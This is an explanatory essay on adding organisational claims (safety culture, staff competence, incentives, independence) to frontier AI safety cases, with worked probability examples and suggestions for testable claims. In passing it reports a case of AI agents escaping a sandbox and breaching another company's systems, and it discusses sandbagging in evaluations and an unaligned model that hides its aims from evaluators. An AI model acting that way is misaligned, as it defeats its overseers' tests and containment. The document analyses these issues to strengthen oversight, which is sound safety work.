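# Organisational arguments in AI safety cases: safety culture, staff competence and incentives

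## What a safety case is, and what AI safety cases have left out

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, railways and oil platforms, and in recent years researchers and a few companies have tried to write them for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models. Most of the published attempts make a technical argument about the model and its safeguards, based on how the model scored on tests and what the filters around it block. But people at the company build those safeguards, run those tests and decide what the results mean, often close to a release date. A sociotechnical argument treats the people, their organisation and the technology as one system. Its organisational part covers how the developer's staff treat risk, whether they can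 do their safety work, what the company rewards, and who checks the answers to these questions.

### The parts of a safety case

A mother claims that if a fire starts in the family's flat at night, the smoke alarm will wake everyone in time to get out. A claim is a statement that needs support before anyone should rely on it. Her evidence is that she fitted a new battery in the spring and that the alarm sounded when she pressed the test button on Sunday. This evidence does not establish the claim by itself, so she needs an argument to connect them: smoke from the kitchen will reach the hall first, where the alarm hangs, everyone can hear it from bed, and the front door is ten steps away.

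There are two objections to her claim. The test button may check the horn and the battery without checking whether the sensor still detects smoke. And her teenage son takes the battery out whenever he burns toast, so the alarm that sounded on Sunday can be without a battery on Tuesday night. Safety engineers call such an objection a defeater, meaning a stated reason why a claim might be false even though the evidence offered for it is true. A better sensor would not fix the second problem, because it comes from how the household treats the alarm.

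Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, add an objective and a scope to argument and evidence. The objective sets what counts as safe enough, and the scope sets the conditions under which the argument holds (this flat, these sleepers, bedroom doors open). They assume that a system is unsafe until somebody shows otherwise. They also want a safety case to be about outcomes, not just the product or the process. A family could still sleep through a fire even if their alarm meets the national standard and they test it every month. In the paper's account, the developer typically writes the case before a major decision such as a release, an independent party reviews it, and a board or a regulator then decides.

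Writers often draw the argument as well as writing it out, and two notations are common. Claims Arguments Evidence (CAE) starts with the main claim at the top. Each argument explains why the narrower claims below it are enough, and at the bottom there should be evidence for every claim that the writer has not marked as an assumption. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which engineers at the University of York developed in the 1990s, also runs from top to bottom, with goals in place of claims, strategies in place of arguments and solutions in place of evidence. Context, assumptions and justifications go in separate boxes beside the main line to show what the writer takes for granted at each step.

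Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, chose CAE because it is the simpler of the two, and used it to argue that a model is too weak at hacking to raise cyber risk. They rely mainly on two kinds of step, decomposition and substitution. Decomposition splits a broad claim into parts, such as that the alarm sounds, the family hears it and the family gets out. Substitution replaces the thing one cares about with something testable, as Sunday's test stands in for a fire. Each step assumes something, either that the parts cover everything or that the stand-in is a fair one, and the writer records that assumption as a side-claim. In the alarm example, the boy with his toast defeats the side-claim that Sunday's test is a fair stand-in for a fire.

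Safety case writers can easily skip the argument and go straight from claim to evidence. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, find an example in the cyber template, where a claim about novel kinds of attack is followed directly by evidence, with no explanation of why that evidence is sufficient. The evidence is mostly about what the developer's staff would do if such an attack appeared.

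### Where safety cases come from

The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, in response to the 1957 Windscale reactor fire. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes this as part of a change in state regulation. Regulators had previously checked whether operators complied with set requirements. Now they set the goal and left the operator, who knew the plant best, to work out how to reach it and to argue that it had. Other British industries adopted them after their own disasters: offshore oil and gas after the 1988 Piper Alpha explosion, the railways after the 1987 King's Cross escalator fire and the 1988 Clapham Junction accident, and most recently high-rise housing after the 2017 Grenfell Tower fire, which killed 72 people.

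According to Buhl and colleagues, critics of the older system argued that companies had little reason to think through the dangers of their own products when they only had to follow design rules. This criticism is stronger for frontier AI, because developers change their methods faster than a regulator could rewrite the rules.

Safety cases are widely used, but it is uncertain whether they make anything safer. Habli and colleagues, who favour them, concede that industries adopt them because they look sensible, not because there is conclusive evidence that they work. Buhl and colleagues report that most practitioners think they do work, while critics think they give false assurance. A safety case can be complete in form without reducing or revealing any risk. Engineers call this failure "paper safety", and a British inquiry made it notorious after the loss of a Nimrod military aircraft in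 2006. No notation prevents it, and Habli and colleagues attribute it to mindset, arguing that the exercise turns into bureaucracy when people adopt the document without the habit of looking for danger. The worth of any safety case, including a purely technical one, therefore already depends on the organisation that produced it.

### What the AI cases left out

The UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI, renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025), a government body that tests frontier models, began researching safety cases in 2024. In August that year, it wrote that it expected AI safety cases to combine several types of evidence, including sociotechnical evidence about how the AI company is organised. It gave the example of a red team, a group whose job is to break the safeguards, that tries and fails. That failure supports the safety case only if somebody can argue that the team was "well-incentivised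 and sufficiently capable", because an unmotivated or unskilled team could fail even if the safeguards were weak.

AISI made the clearest statement three months later, in *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, the post that accompanied the cyber template in November 2024. It wrote that the template covered only a subset of the relevant arguments, and that a full safety case for a current system would also include sociotechnical ones, such as that the organisation has an appropriate safety culture and that the relevant staff have appropriate knowledge and training. Goemans and colleagues argued for neither in their template, and they mentioned incentives only among the defeaters, as reasons why a developer or an evaluator might not do what the argument requires.

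The institute said in the same post that future research would examine what else full safety cases might need. No such research on the organisational side has appeared on its blog. AISI filed three posts there under safety cases, the last in February 2025. That post, *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, lists open problems such as how to word the top claim, which notation to use and how to quantify confidence, but it does not list culture or staff. AISI has published dozens of posts since, up to late October 2026, and none has a title or summary that announces work on safety culture or staff competence as part of a safety case. The closest is a post of 12 October 2026 on the challenges that frontier AI organisations face, and its summary is about technical practices.

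The institute has not dropped the idea, though. In a 2025 report that Habli and colleagues quote, it wrote that frontier safety cases "should make arguments about more than just the technical system". Researchers disagree about how much more. *Safety Cases*, the institute's 2025 paper on the method by Hilton, Buhl and colleagues, discusses how developers can use safety cases to demonstrate safety to decision-makers. Feakins and colleagues read it as implying that arguments about organisational and training culture matter only for "low-capability systems". They disagree, arguing that the more capable and opaque a system is, the more likely it is to need a safe organisation around it. Their objection is part of a wider complaint that AI safety cases argue from tests on a finished model. Aerospace engineers also test their engines, but they base their confidence on decisions that people in their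 organisation made throughout the design process.

Safety depends more on people as models become more capable. For weak models, a developer can argue that the model could not do serious harm even without safeguards. For stronger ones, as AISI itself wrote, the developer will need further arguments, for example that its safeguards prevent misuse. Somebody has to keep those safeguards running and respond when they are triggered, so safety depends on the organisation even if the safety case omits it. There is still a reason to omit it. Evidence about culture is soft, and a developer who has to show that a catastrophe is extremely unlikely may not want to rely on it.

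A very early sketch of an AI safety case, by Buhl and colleagues, already leaves out evidence about the staff it relies on. It imagines a model whose developer must show that the yearly chance of an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below one in ten million. An AI assistant watches how people use the model and flags suspected violations "to a member of staff". The listed evidence is a risk report, expert consultation, capability evaluations, a red-team report and a forecast of future capabilities. None of it covers whether anyone is on duty to receive the flag, understands it or may act on it. Buhl and colleagues offer the sketch only as an illustration and rest its main argument on the model's weakness, so it would be unfair to call the omission an error, but it does reflect where attention went.

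Company policies do not supply the missing organisational argument either. By December 2025 twelve companies had published frontier safety policies, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Such a policy sets out how a developer plans to assess and reduce risk across all its frontier models, whereas a safety case is about one system. A company can therefore publish both without arguing that it is able and likely to carry out its policy.

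European rules give developers a further reason to explain how they manage risk. In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice, which providers of general-purpose AI models can use to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter is for providers whose models pose systemic risk. Only signatories take on the Code's commitments, but the Act's own duties have applied since 2 August 2025 to every provider that puts a new general-purpose model on the EU market.

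### Culture, competence, incentives and independence

AISI's two examples are culture and training. Its remark about red teams suggests a third, incentives, and the outside reviewer in nearly every account of safety cases suggests a fourth, independence. A safety case should treat the four separately because each can fail while the others hold, although people tend to group them as "good culture".

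Safety culture is the shared habits, beliefs and priorities that decide how an organisation treats risk in practice. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on the lessons of past disasters for AI, describes culture as a kind of permission, which lets a junior pilot override a senior one when safety requires it. The paper also warns against treating culture as a component that managers can install.

Competence is the demonstrated ability of a person or team to do a given safety task under working conditions. A certificate is at most weak evidence of it. Incentives are the rewards and penalties for speed and for caution. They act on staff through bonuses, promotion and standing among colleagues, and on the company through revenue, investors and rivals' launches. Independence means that those who check safety are free from the influence of people and interests that gain from a favourable answer.

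Two hypothetical teams each test a new model for dangerous hacking skills. Both get low scores, but the scores are worthless because a faulty tool cut the model off halfway through every task.

Suppose two teams' runs end early, and the logs show it. The first team has excellent engineers, and one of them spots the fault within the hour. But the launch is on Thursday, and she remembers that the colleague who held up the last release now does dull work in another department, so she says nothing. On the second team, anyone can stop a meeting, the manager thanks people for bad news, and the team posts its logs where the whole company can see them, but nobody on the team can read the logs well enough to notice the fault. Both teams report the same low score to management, with the same signatures under it.

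Training would not help the frightened team, nor would a campaign for openness help the candid one. The right remedy for the frightened team also depends on why people are afraid. If the company punishes delay, it has an incentive problem and can change what it punishes. If nobody has been punished for years and people keep quiet because people there always have, the problem is cultural, and new rewards may change very little.

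An independent checker with no stake in Thursday's launch could report what the engineer would not, provided that the checker gets the logs as well as the score. On the candid team, the same checker is useful only if he reads logs better than the team does, because independence does not make him more skilled at finding problems.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, argue that a good safety case is no longer sufficient evidence that the people who created it understood the system. Developers now write and review under more time pressure, and AI tools can produce a coherent document that no person has understood. They propose that the decision-maker make a separate, small safety case for the claim that he or she understands enough to decide. The evidence would be the decision-maker's ability to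 explain the main case, reason with it, predict from it, challenge it and revise it. They have devised tests for each of these abilities but have not yet tried them on anyone.

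## Where a technical safety argument relies on people

Some claims in a technical safety argument hold only if someone at the company did a job well, but few of them mention that person. A reviewer can find these claims by asking of each claim in the argument whether the evidence could be exactly as reported and the claim still be false because of something a person did or failed to do. If it could, she notes that person's role and whether the claim depends on their competence, candour or freedom to object. Each note identifies an organisational claim that the safety case needs but does not yet include.

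The 2024 cyber template by Goemans and colleagues relies on the model's weakness at hacking rather than on safeguards, so it should depend on people less than most safety arguments do. The developer has no filters to maintain and, for known kinds of attack, no alarms to respond to.

### The cyber template, claim by claim

The safety case's top-level claim is that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Goemans and colleagues set no numerical threshold, because they think nobody can yet measure a frontier model's risk well enough to compare it with one, and they accept that the wording leaves a lot to interpretation. They also assume that somebody outside the safety case has already weighed the model's benefits and decided how much risk is tolerable. At a company with no regulator to do this, the person who interprets "unacceptable" may be the one whose launch depends on it, so the organisational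 factor noted here is freedom to object. In established safety practice, as Feakins and colleagues describe it, a "risk owner" is responsible for either accepting the remaining risk or spending more to reduce it.

The next step divides attacks into conventional ones, which resemble attacks people have seen before, and novel ones. Every attack is one or the other by definition, and this is probably the only step in the template whose truth doesn't depend on the staff.

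Nobody can test a model for a kind of attack that nobody has thought of, so for novel attacks the argument depends on what the developer does after release. The developer has to show that it monitors the model's use and the wider threat landscape, that it will revise the safety case when something new turns up, and that it can take the model offline in an emergency. Analysts need the competence to recognise an unfamiliar attack among thousands of familiar ones, and staff need the candour to say that a safety case their colleagues signed no longer holds. Somebody also has to be free to switch off a product that is earning money, on evidence that will probably still be incomplete.

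Goemans and colleagues list this last difficulty as a defeater, since developers have strong incentives against shutting a model down or withdrawing it from the market. Another is that harm may spread faster than the people monitoring can react. They leave the answers to both for a fuller safety case. If the developer has published the model's weights (the files anyone needs to run a copy), an emergency protocol is little use because nobody can recall the copies, so the people who assess the model before release have to be right the first time.

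Revision also matters to people who did not write the safety case. Buhl and colleagues imagine an incident response team dealing with a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model past its safeguards) posted on social media. The team reads the safety case to decide whether the existing safeguards are enough. If the product has changed since launch but nobody has revised the case, the team may be reassured by an outdated description.

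The argument for conventional attacks is more technical. It starts from risk models, each of which combines an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, a technical person with no security expertise uses the AI model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure, performing as well as a cybersecurity apprentice. Developers must cover at least the easiest scenarios, because a model too weak for these is unlikely to be dangerous in harder ones.

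Every later step depends on which scenarios the staff chose, so the argument relies on their competence. If they leave out targeted phishing because none of them has ever worked on fraud, the model can fail every later test of its capabilities and still be dangerous. Choosing scenarios is harder because some attack methods are kept secret for national security reasons, so Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers work with national cybersecurity authorities.

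In the template, the developer then tests the model on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player has to find a string of characters hidden in a target system. One set tests whether the model can find weaknesses and another tests whether it can exploit them. Each set has score thresholds that correspond to levels of human attacker. The developer also has to use experts' estimates or experiments with human players to argue that a model that fails these challenges would fail at real attacks.

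Staff can seriously undermine a safety argument without falsifying anything. Suppose the threshold for concern is 25%, and a model solves 18 of 60 candidate challenges, or 30%. The team then discards ten challenges as badly worded, all of them among the 18. The model now solves 8 out of 50, or 16%, and passes. Every recorded run is genuine, and some of the ten challenges may really have been badly worded. Goemans and colleagues recognise that commercial pressure could lead evaluators to choose tasks on which the model does poorly, and they propose that outsiders validate the choice or that evaluators follow a task standard. But an outsider can detect this kind of selection only if someone on the team volunteers all 60 challenges, so the claim depends more on the staff's candour than on their skill.

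The last stage is the test itself. In one version, called a human uplift experiment, volunteers attempt the tasks with the model's help. A volunteer who gives up after an hour makes the model look weaker than it would be for a motivated person with a month to spend. In an automated version, the model works through the tasks alone or with occasional hints.

A low score on a dangerous-capability test supports the safety argument only if the evaluators got as much out of the model as the relevant attacker could. This work, called elicitation, at its most thorough means trying many prompts, giving the model tools such as a web browser and training it further on relevant data, round after round, until spurious failures stop and more effort improves the score little. Somebody has to decide when that point has come. A team whose score has risen from 10% to 18% in two weeks, and is still rising when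 the report is due, can report 18% without saying anything false. A reviewer would need the scores from every round to see that the team stopped too early.

Goemans and colleagues want independent reviewers to read the elicitation report together with transcripts of individual runs. As less direct evidence, they accept that the team followed outside guidelines, or that auditors have examined the company's quality management, for instance against ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Those audits are the closest the template comes to evidence about how the company is run, and it uses them only as evidence that the elicitation was sound.

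A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought that models at the time were very unlikely to be able to do this. Their main check is to train the model further on examples of the task done well, which should bring out any ability it is hiding. They concede that this can fail if the examples are poor. A foreign intelligence service may also have better examples than the evaluators do. So the claim that the model is not hiding anything also needs a note on the competence of whoever collected the examples.

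A safety case should also note where it relies on its reviewers. Buhl and colleagues expect safety cases to be most useful, for now, for decisions inside companies, so the reviewers may be the writer's colleagues. Red teams that attack the safeguards have a further weakness. AISI points out that someone sets the limits on such a team, such as whether it may keep refining a jailbreak after each failure. A manager who forbids this makes the safeguards look stronger, however skilled and honest the team is, so the safety case should note that the result depends on the manager.

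### How a small chance of a flaw dominates a small risk

The cyber template treats each supported claim as simply true, although Goemans and colleagues suggest that later versions could attach a probability to each one. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show why this matters most when the claimed risk is tiny. They were writing about events such as asteroid impacts, and about the fear that a particle collider might destroy humanity. Suppose an expert report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure is the chance that the catastrophe happens if the report's argument is sound. The reader wants to know the chance that it happens at all, and for this she also has to consider that the argument may be flawed:

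P(harm) = P(harm | sound) × P(sound) + P(harm | flawed) × P(flawed)

The vertical bar means "given that the argument is". In their example, Ord and colleagues suppose that the report has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening. The total probability of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure.

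The same sum works for a safety case, here with invented numbers. A developer argues that a model has a 0.0001 chance of causing serious harm, or 1 in 10,000. A reviewer thinks that there is a 2% chance that the argument is flawed, and a 5% chance of serious harm if it is:

P(harm) = 0.0001 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.000098 + 0.001 ≈ 0.0011

The total is eleven times what the developer claimed, and about nine-tenths of it comes from the possible flaw. Suppose the developer can make only one improvement. A technical result ten times as good, with a risk of 0.00001 if the argument is sound, would cut the total by about 8%, to about 0.0010. Even a perfect technical result would cut it by only 9%. Halving the chance of a flaw, perhaps by paying outsiders to repeat the evaluation from scratch, would cut the total by about 45%, to about 0.0006.

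The 2% is a guess, but Ord and colleagues offer a way to break it into parts. An argument is sound if its background theory is adequate, the model it builds on that theory is adequate and the calculations are correct, so one can estimate the probability of each separately and multiply them. In the cyber template, the theory might be that capture-the-flag scores predict real hacking. The model would be the choice of risk models and challenges, and the calculation would be the runs and the scoring. Estimates of 99.5% for the theory, 99% for the model and 99.5% for the calculation don't look pessimistic, but their product is about 98%, which leaves a 2% chance of a flaw.

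Evidence on how often careful people make mistakes suggests that 2% may be optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in about 1 to 2% of the drugs they give, even with a patient's life at stake. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors. These figures are old and come from medicine and science, and many of the errors would not have changed a conclusion. But the scientists mostly had more time than the few weeks available before a launch, and a safety case has many steps that all have to hold.

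Ord and colleagues set deliberate fraud aside. A reviewer of a company's safety case cannot ignore milder forms of dishonesty, such as the ten discarded challenges, because the company gains from a favourable conclusion. This is one reason to ask about incentives and candour as well as competence.

Ord and colleagues acknowledge that a flaw can also mean the true risk is lower than the report claims, but when the claimed risk is already close to zero, almost any other value is higher. For the same reason, the correction hardly matters for ordinary risks. If a report puts the chance of an event at 10%, allowing for a flaw might move it to 10.001%. The organisational argument therefore matters most where the technical argument claims the lowest risk. The early sketch of an AI safety case described in the previous section aimed to show a yearly risk below one in ten million. If a flaw would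 bring a 5% chance of that harm, the chance of a flaw would have to be below one in 500,000, and it is hard to imagine what evidence could persuade a reviewer of that.

### When safeguards fail together

Ord and colleagues think a developer can reduce the risk of relying on a flawed argument by adding a second one. If the second is independent of the first, the chance that both are flawed is smaller than the chance that the first is. Engineers use the same reasoning when they put several safeguards in a row, and in both cases the reasoning depends on independence.

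Suppose a model can write working cyberattacks, and three safeguards are meant to stop criminals from using it to do so. A filter blocks dangerous requests, a monitor flags suspicious accounts, and a person on duty suspends those accounts. Each safeguard fails on 1 attempt in 100. If the failures are independent, all three fail on 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 of attempts, or 1 in a million.

Now suppose that 5% of each safeguard's failures come from one organisational cause that disables all three at once. Each safeguard still fails on 100 of every 10,000 attempts, but 5 of those failures come from the shared cause and fall on the same attempts for all three. The criminal therefore gets through 5 times in 10,000, or 1 in 2,000. Coincidences among the other failures add less than 1 in a million. The defences are about 500 times weaker than they looked.

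Such a cause can be ordinary. For example, the same four engineers might tune the filter, set the monitor's threshold and cover the duty rota, and all be busy with the launch in launch week. Or everyone might become less strict because a senior manager asks them to after customers complain about refusals and suspended accounts.

More technology does little to reduce this risk. Adding a fourth safeguard that is open to the same cause leaves the figure at about 1 in 2,000, and so does making the three safeguards ten times better at everything except the shared cause. Halving the share of failures that have the common cause, from 5% to 2.5%, lowers the figure to 1 in 4,000. The common cause would have to account for 1 failure in 10,000, instead of 1 in 20, to be no more likely than coincidence to defeat all three safeguards.

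The 5% is invented, and a developer would struggle to measure the real share. Engineers who test each safeguard separately learn how often each one fails, but not how often they fail together. A joint test could also miss understaffing as a cause if staff know about the test in advance and fill the rota that day.

Reliance on the person on duty deserves particular scrutiny, because people tend to count on a human to catch what the machines miss. Habli and colleagues note that designers who automated part of a risky task have usually relied on human oversight as a central protection. They argue that AI makes this oversight harder, partly for technical reasons, such as decisions nobody can interpret, and partly because of the culture of the overseers' organisation.

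Two arguments that each have a 2% chance of being flawed will both be flawed in 4 cases out of 10,000 if they are independent. If 5% of the flaws have a common cause that affects both arguments, the figure rises to about 14 in 10,000. A developer might present a test of the model's abilities and a separate test of its safeguards. If one team ran both tests in the same hurried fortnight and reported to the same vice-president, a reviewer should give the second test less credit.

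A common cause does no such extra damage in a chain of steps that must all hold. If the same rushed two weeks lead to mistakes in both the choice of challenges and the scoring, the argument is flawed, but either mistake alone would have made it so. The reviewer should therefore look for common causes mainly where the developer claims that one thing will work if another fails.

### Whether the organisation matters more for stronger models

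Feakins and colleagues object that Hilton and colleagues confine organisational arguments to weak models. The objection depends on what they take the paper to "imply", which is their own word, and they offer it as an example of a subject that the paper leaves relatively unexplored. They may therefore be reading a short passage as a firmer claim than Hilton and colleagues intended.

It is also hard to reconcile with what the same institute has written elsewhere. AISI said in 2024 that it expected evidence about organisation within the AI company, while introducing a programme that focused on loss of control and on models more advanced than any that then existed. Its 2025 remark that safety cases should cover more than the technical system was about frontier systems, not weak ones. Perhaps nobody holds the position that Feakins and colleagues attack, at least in such a stark form.

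The position has some merit, though. With a weak model, much of the danger comes from careless people, so good training and sensible habits may be most of what safety requires. But the claim that "our staff are conscientious" is not firm enough to support the safety argument for a strong model.

The formula from Ord and colleagues can test the two positions against each other. A more capable model can do more harm if the argument for its safety is wrong. The table changes only the chance of harm if the argument is flawed. It keeps the earlier example's risk of 0.0001 if the argument is sound and its 2% chance of a flaw.

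| Chance of harm if the argument is flawed | Total chance of harm | Cut from a technical result ten times better | Cut from half the chance of a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (weak model) | 0.00012 | 75% | 8% |
| 5% | 0.0011 | 8% | 45% |
| 50% (very capable model) | 0.010 | 1% | 50% |

The developer should spend its money on the technical result for the weak model, but for the very capable one, a better technical result adds almost nothing until people have better reason to trust the argument. This supports Feakins and colleagues. The table probably understates their case because it keeps the chance of a flaw at 2% throughout, even though staff understand a more capable and more opaque model less well and so are more likely to be wrong about it.

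The calculation also explains why the opposite view can seem right. As a model becomes more powerful, its developers' good character becomes a less convincing direct reason to think the model is harmless, but a more important reason to believe their test results, because more depends on those results.

Feakins and colleagues also criticise Hilton and colleagues for dividing safety cases into parts, such as a "pretraining safety case" for the first and largest stage of a model's training. They think this breaks up what should be a judgement of the whole system. In practice, the division also makes organisational questions easy to neglect. Whether an engineer can object without harming her career matters at every stage of a model's life, so the writer of each part can leave it to the others. The worked example by Feakins and colleagues does not solve this. It covers controls in development,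 at deployment and afterwards, but takes its evidence from published research on frontier AI safety, which cannot show how any particular company's staff behave.

Others outside this dispute also want to look beyond the single model. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) quotes the International AI Safety Report, an expert review for governments, which defines system safety as covering management as well as engineering and, for general-purpose AI, including "organisational structures, and human factors". Miles Brundage, in *Why We Need to Think Bigger in AI Policy (Literally)*, argues that policymakers should pay more attention to a company's overall safety and security practices and less to the properties of individual systems. Neither point establishes how much weight a safety case can give to evidence about an organisation. But if Brundage is right, a company could at least reuse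 that evidence for its next model, since the same people work on it.

### A good organisation with an unaligned model

A critic could accept the arithmetic and still argue that no culture makes a highly capable model safe if it is unaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers did not intend. A company could have skilled, candid and unhurried staff, and a model that hides its aims too well for anyone to detect. The evaluators would do everything right and find nothing. The reviewers would be free to object but have no reason to, and the company would release the model despite its excellent culture.

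This is correct, and it means that better management may reduce risk by less than the earlier calculation suggests. Buhl and colleagues write that researchers do not yet know how to make robust arguments that frontier AI systems are safe. Part of the chance of a flaw therefore comes from the state of the science, and no company can remove that part by managing its staff better. If the state of the science accounts for three-quarters of the 2%, organisational failings account for only 0.5%, and perfect management would cut the total risk in the first example by about 23%. A company could achieve the 45% cut only if it could halve the whole chance of a flaw. For a model like the critic's, nearly all of that chance may come from the state of the science.

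A good culture cannot replace a missing technical argument, because culture affects safety through what people do. *Unsafe at any AUC* describes culture as a field of norms and meanings through which people "grasp for the 'right' ways to act". If no available test would reveal the model's dangers and no available safeguard would contain it, people cannot find a right way to test or contain it.

The critic's company can still decide not to release the model. It is enough for a candid evaluator to report that her tests could not have caught the model hiding anything, and for her managers to treat "we cannot tell" as a reason to wait. In a worse company, she might report the same clean results but leave out this limitation. The model is equally dangerous in both companies, but only the worse one is likely to release it.

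The critic might reply that a company under commercial pressure will not wait, whatever its evaluator says. That is a prediction about incentives and who has the authority to stop a release, and a safety case can address it with evidence of what the company did when someone last asked it to wait. But the critic's argument does rule out presenting a developer's culture as a separate reason to believe that the model is safe, alongside the test results. The developer should tie each organisational claim to the technical claim that depends on it, for example by showing that the evaluators stopped because further rounds gained nothing, and not because the report was due.

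## Writing the organisational claims

An organisational claim is useful in a safety case only if some event or record could contradict it. "We have a strong safety culture" does not meet this standard, because a developer can say it after a year without incidents or, by citing the lessons learned, after a bad one. A reviewer cannot test the claim, so she ends up relying on her impression of the company.

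Suppose a frontier developer runs AI agents on its own research computers. The agents are models that work through long tasks with tools such as a web browser, and a monitoring program sends an alert when one of them does something that looks dangerous. The developer claims that "alerts about dangerous actions by our AI agents are seen and acted on by people in time". This is better than the sentence about culture, because an ignored alert would count against it. But it doesn't specify which people respond, how quickly they must do so, or whether the claim holds at night.

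### What a testable claim contains

To make a claim testable, the writer states which role will perform which task, under what conditions, to what standard and between which dates.

OpenAI came close to this in August 2026, a month after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. If the alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects its safety, security and research teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The rule covers all evaluations and reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for success) with tools, for models at least as capable as one called Sol.

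OpenAI therefore gives a task, a standard and some conditions, but no period. The role is vague because three teams share it, and each could assume that another is dealing with the alert. "Aims" and "expects" describe intentions, so the statements would still be true in a month when every alert waited until morning.

The role should be one that somebody holds at any given hour, such as the engineer on call. A team is a less reliable choice because companies reorganise teams. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* counts the preparedness team as the third safety structure OpenAI has taken apart, after superalignment and AGI readiness. If a safety case had relied on "review by the preparedness team", it would have been hard to tell after the split whether the claim was false or just out of date.

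The task named in a claim should be the one that reduces the risk, such as examining an alert, rather than a step before it, such as acknowledging the alert. Under guidelines that OpenAI published in September 2026, a training run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. This is a sensible safeguard, but staff can acknowledge an alert without examining it, so the claim that "staff acknowledge alerts within five minutes" could be true even if nobody examined any of them.

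Writers who copy the task and conditions from a written procedure may describe work that nobody does. Habli and colleagues give the example of intensive care nurses, who are supposed to have a written prescription before they start an infusion. In an emergency, or when the doctor is too busy to write one, they start anyway on the understanding that the doctor will write it later. The nurses are doing their job well, but a claim based on the procedure would be false. The engineer on call may also depart from the written procedure, so the writer should ask her what she does on a bad night before drafting the claim.

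Averages make poor standards. If engineers deal with 99 alerts in one minute each and leave the hundredth for five hours, their average response time is about four minutes, even though the hundredth may be the only alert that mattered. Habli and colleagues set better standards for a satellite system that detects wildfires. The system must inform the emergency services within 3 hours of a fire starting and identify 95% of the active fires its instrument picks up. It must also raise no more false alarms than the current service, which averages 52 a month, because fire crews sent to a false alarm are unavailable for a real fire. A monitor that wakes an engineer with ten false alarms a night needs a similar limit.

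"In time" depends on how fast the harm could happen. OpenAI replayed the activity from the Hugging Face incident through its new monitoring system. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain them. That was more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face, so people with another half-hour to decide would have had plenty of time. But another agent might steal a password and use it within ten minutes. The writer has to state the fastest serious harm she is considering and argue that the standard is quick enough for it.

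Feakins and colleagues object to turning safety case arguments into hard standards, because a safety case is meant to let each developer fit the argument to its own setting. Their objection applies to a regulator who imposes the same 30 minutes on every company, but less to a developer that chooses its own figure, explains it and shortens it when its agents get faster.

The period a claim covers is the one in which people will rely on it. Managers who approve a safety case in December will rely on it from January, although the evidence comes from the autumn. A writer who reports only how quickly staff responded in the autumn still needs to argue that the next six months will be similar.

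Here are three weak claims with repaired versions, all for the period from January to June:

| Weak claim | Repaired claim |
|---|---|
| We have a strong safety culture. | Researchers who see an agent exceed its permissions will report it the same day, even in the fortnight before a release, in at least 9 of every 10 cases that a later search of the logs finds. |
| Our responders are highly trained. | Any engineer on the night rota, working alone, will recognise at least 19 of every 20 genuine alerts within 15 minutes. |
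| Our safety advisory group may review our decisions. | No model will move from research to internal use until the safety advisory group has had two working days with the evidence and has approved the move in writing, even if the company has announced a launch date. |

The first repaired claim includes a search of the logs to find cases that nobody reported. If the developer counted only reported cases, its score would always be perfect. An engineer could meet the second claim by treating every alert as genuine, so the writer should pair it with a limit on how often engineers stop harmless runs.

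The third weak claim is close to the wording of OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which says that the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group. That statement would be true even if the group reviewed none of them. The post is a public explanation, not a safety case, and it also says that a model needs a safety review to advance to the next stage. Still, anyone using the statement in a safety case would have to change "may" to "will" and check whether the new claim was true.

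Repairing the claims has a drawback, because a company can meet every narrow claim and still have a bad culture. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's launch safety reports, resigned and argued that people need to look deeper than rules and "talk about culture". The blogger thezvi quotes him in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* and adds that people determined to game rules will always manage it. Staff could game the first claim in the table, for instance, by deciding that an agent had not quite exceeded its permissions.

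The writer can keep the broad claim about culture, put the narrow claims beneath it and add a side-claim that together they fairly represent it. A reviewer can then challenge the side-claim, for example by asking whether researchers who readily report an agent's misbehaviour would also report their own mistakes. If nobody knows, the case should record that. Robinson is probably right that any list of claims will leave out some of what matters about a culture, but a reviewer who has only the broad claim cannot find out what has been left out.

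### Where to put the claims

One option is to divide the top-level claim into a technical branch and an organisational branch. Wasil and colleagues made a similar division in *Affirmative safety* (2024), proposing that developers of high-risk AI support their safety cases with operational as well as technical evidence. Their examples of operational evidence were information security, safety culture and the capacity to respond to emergencies.

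Self-driving car companies have published such a branch. In 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's self-driving unit later published a safety case framework, as did Aurora, which bought the unit. Both frameworks include claims about how the vehicle drives and copes with faults, and a claim that the enterprise behind it is trustworthy.

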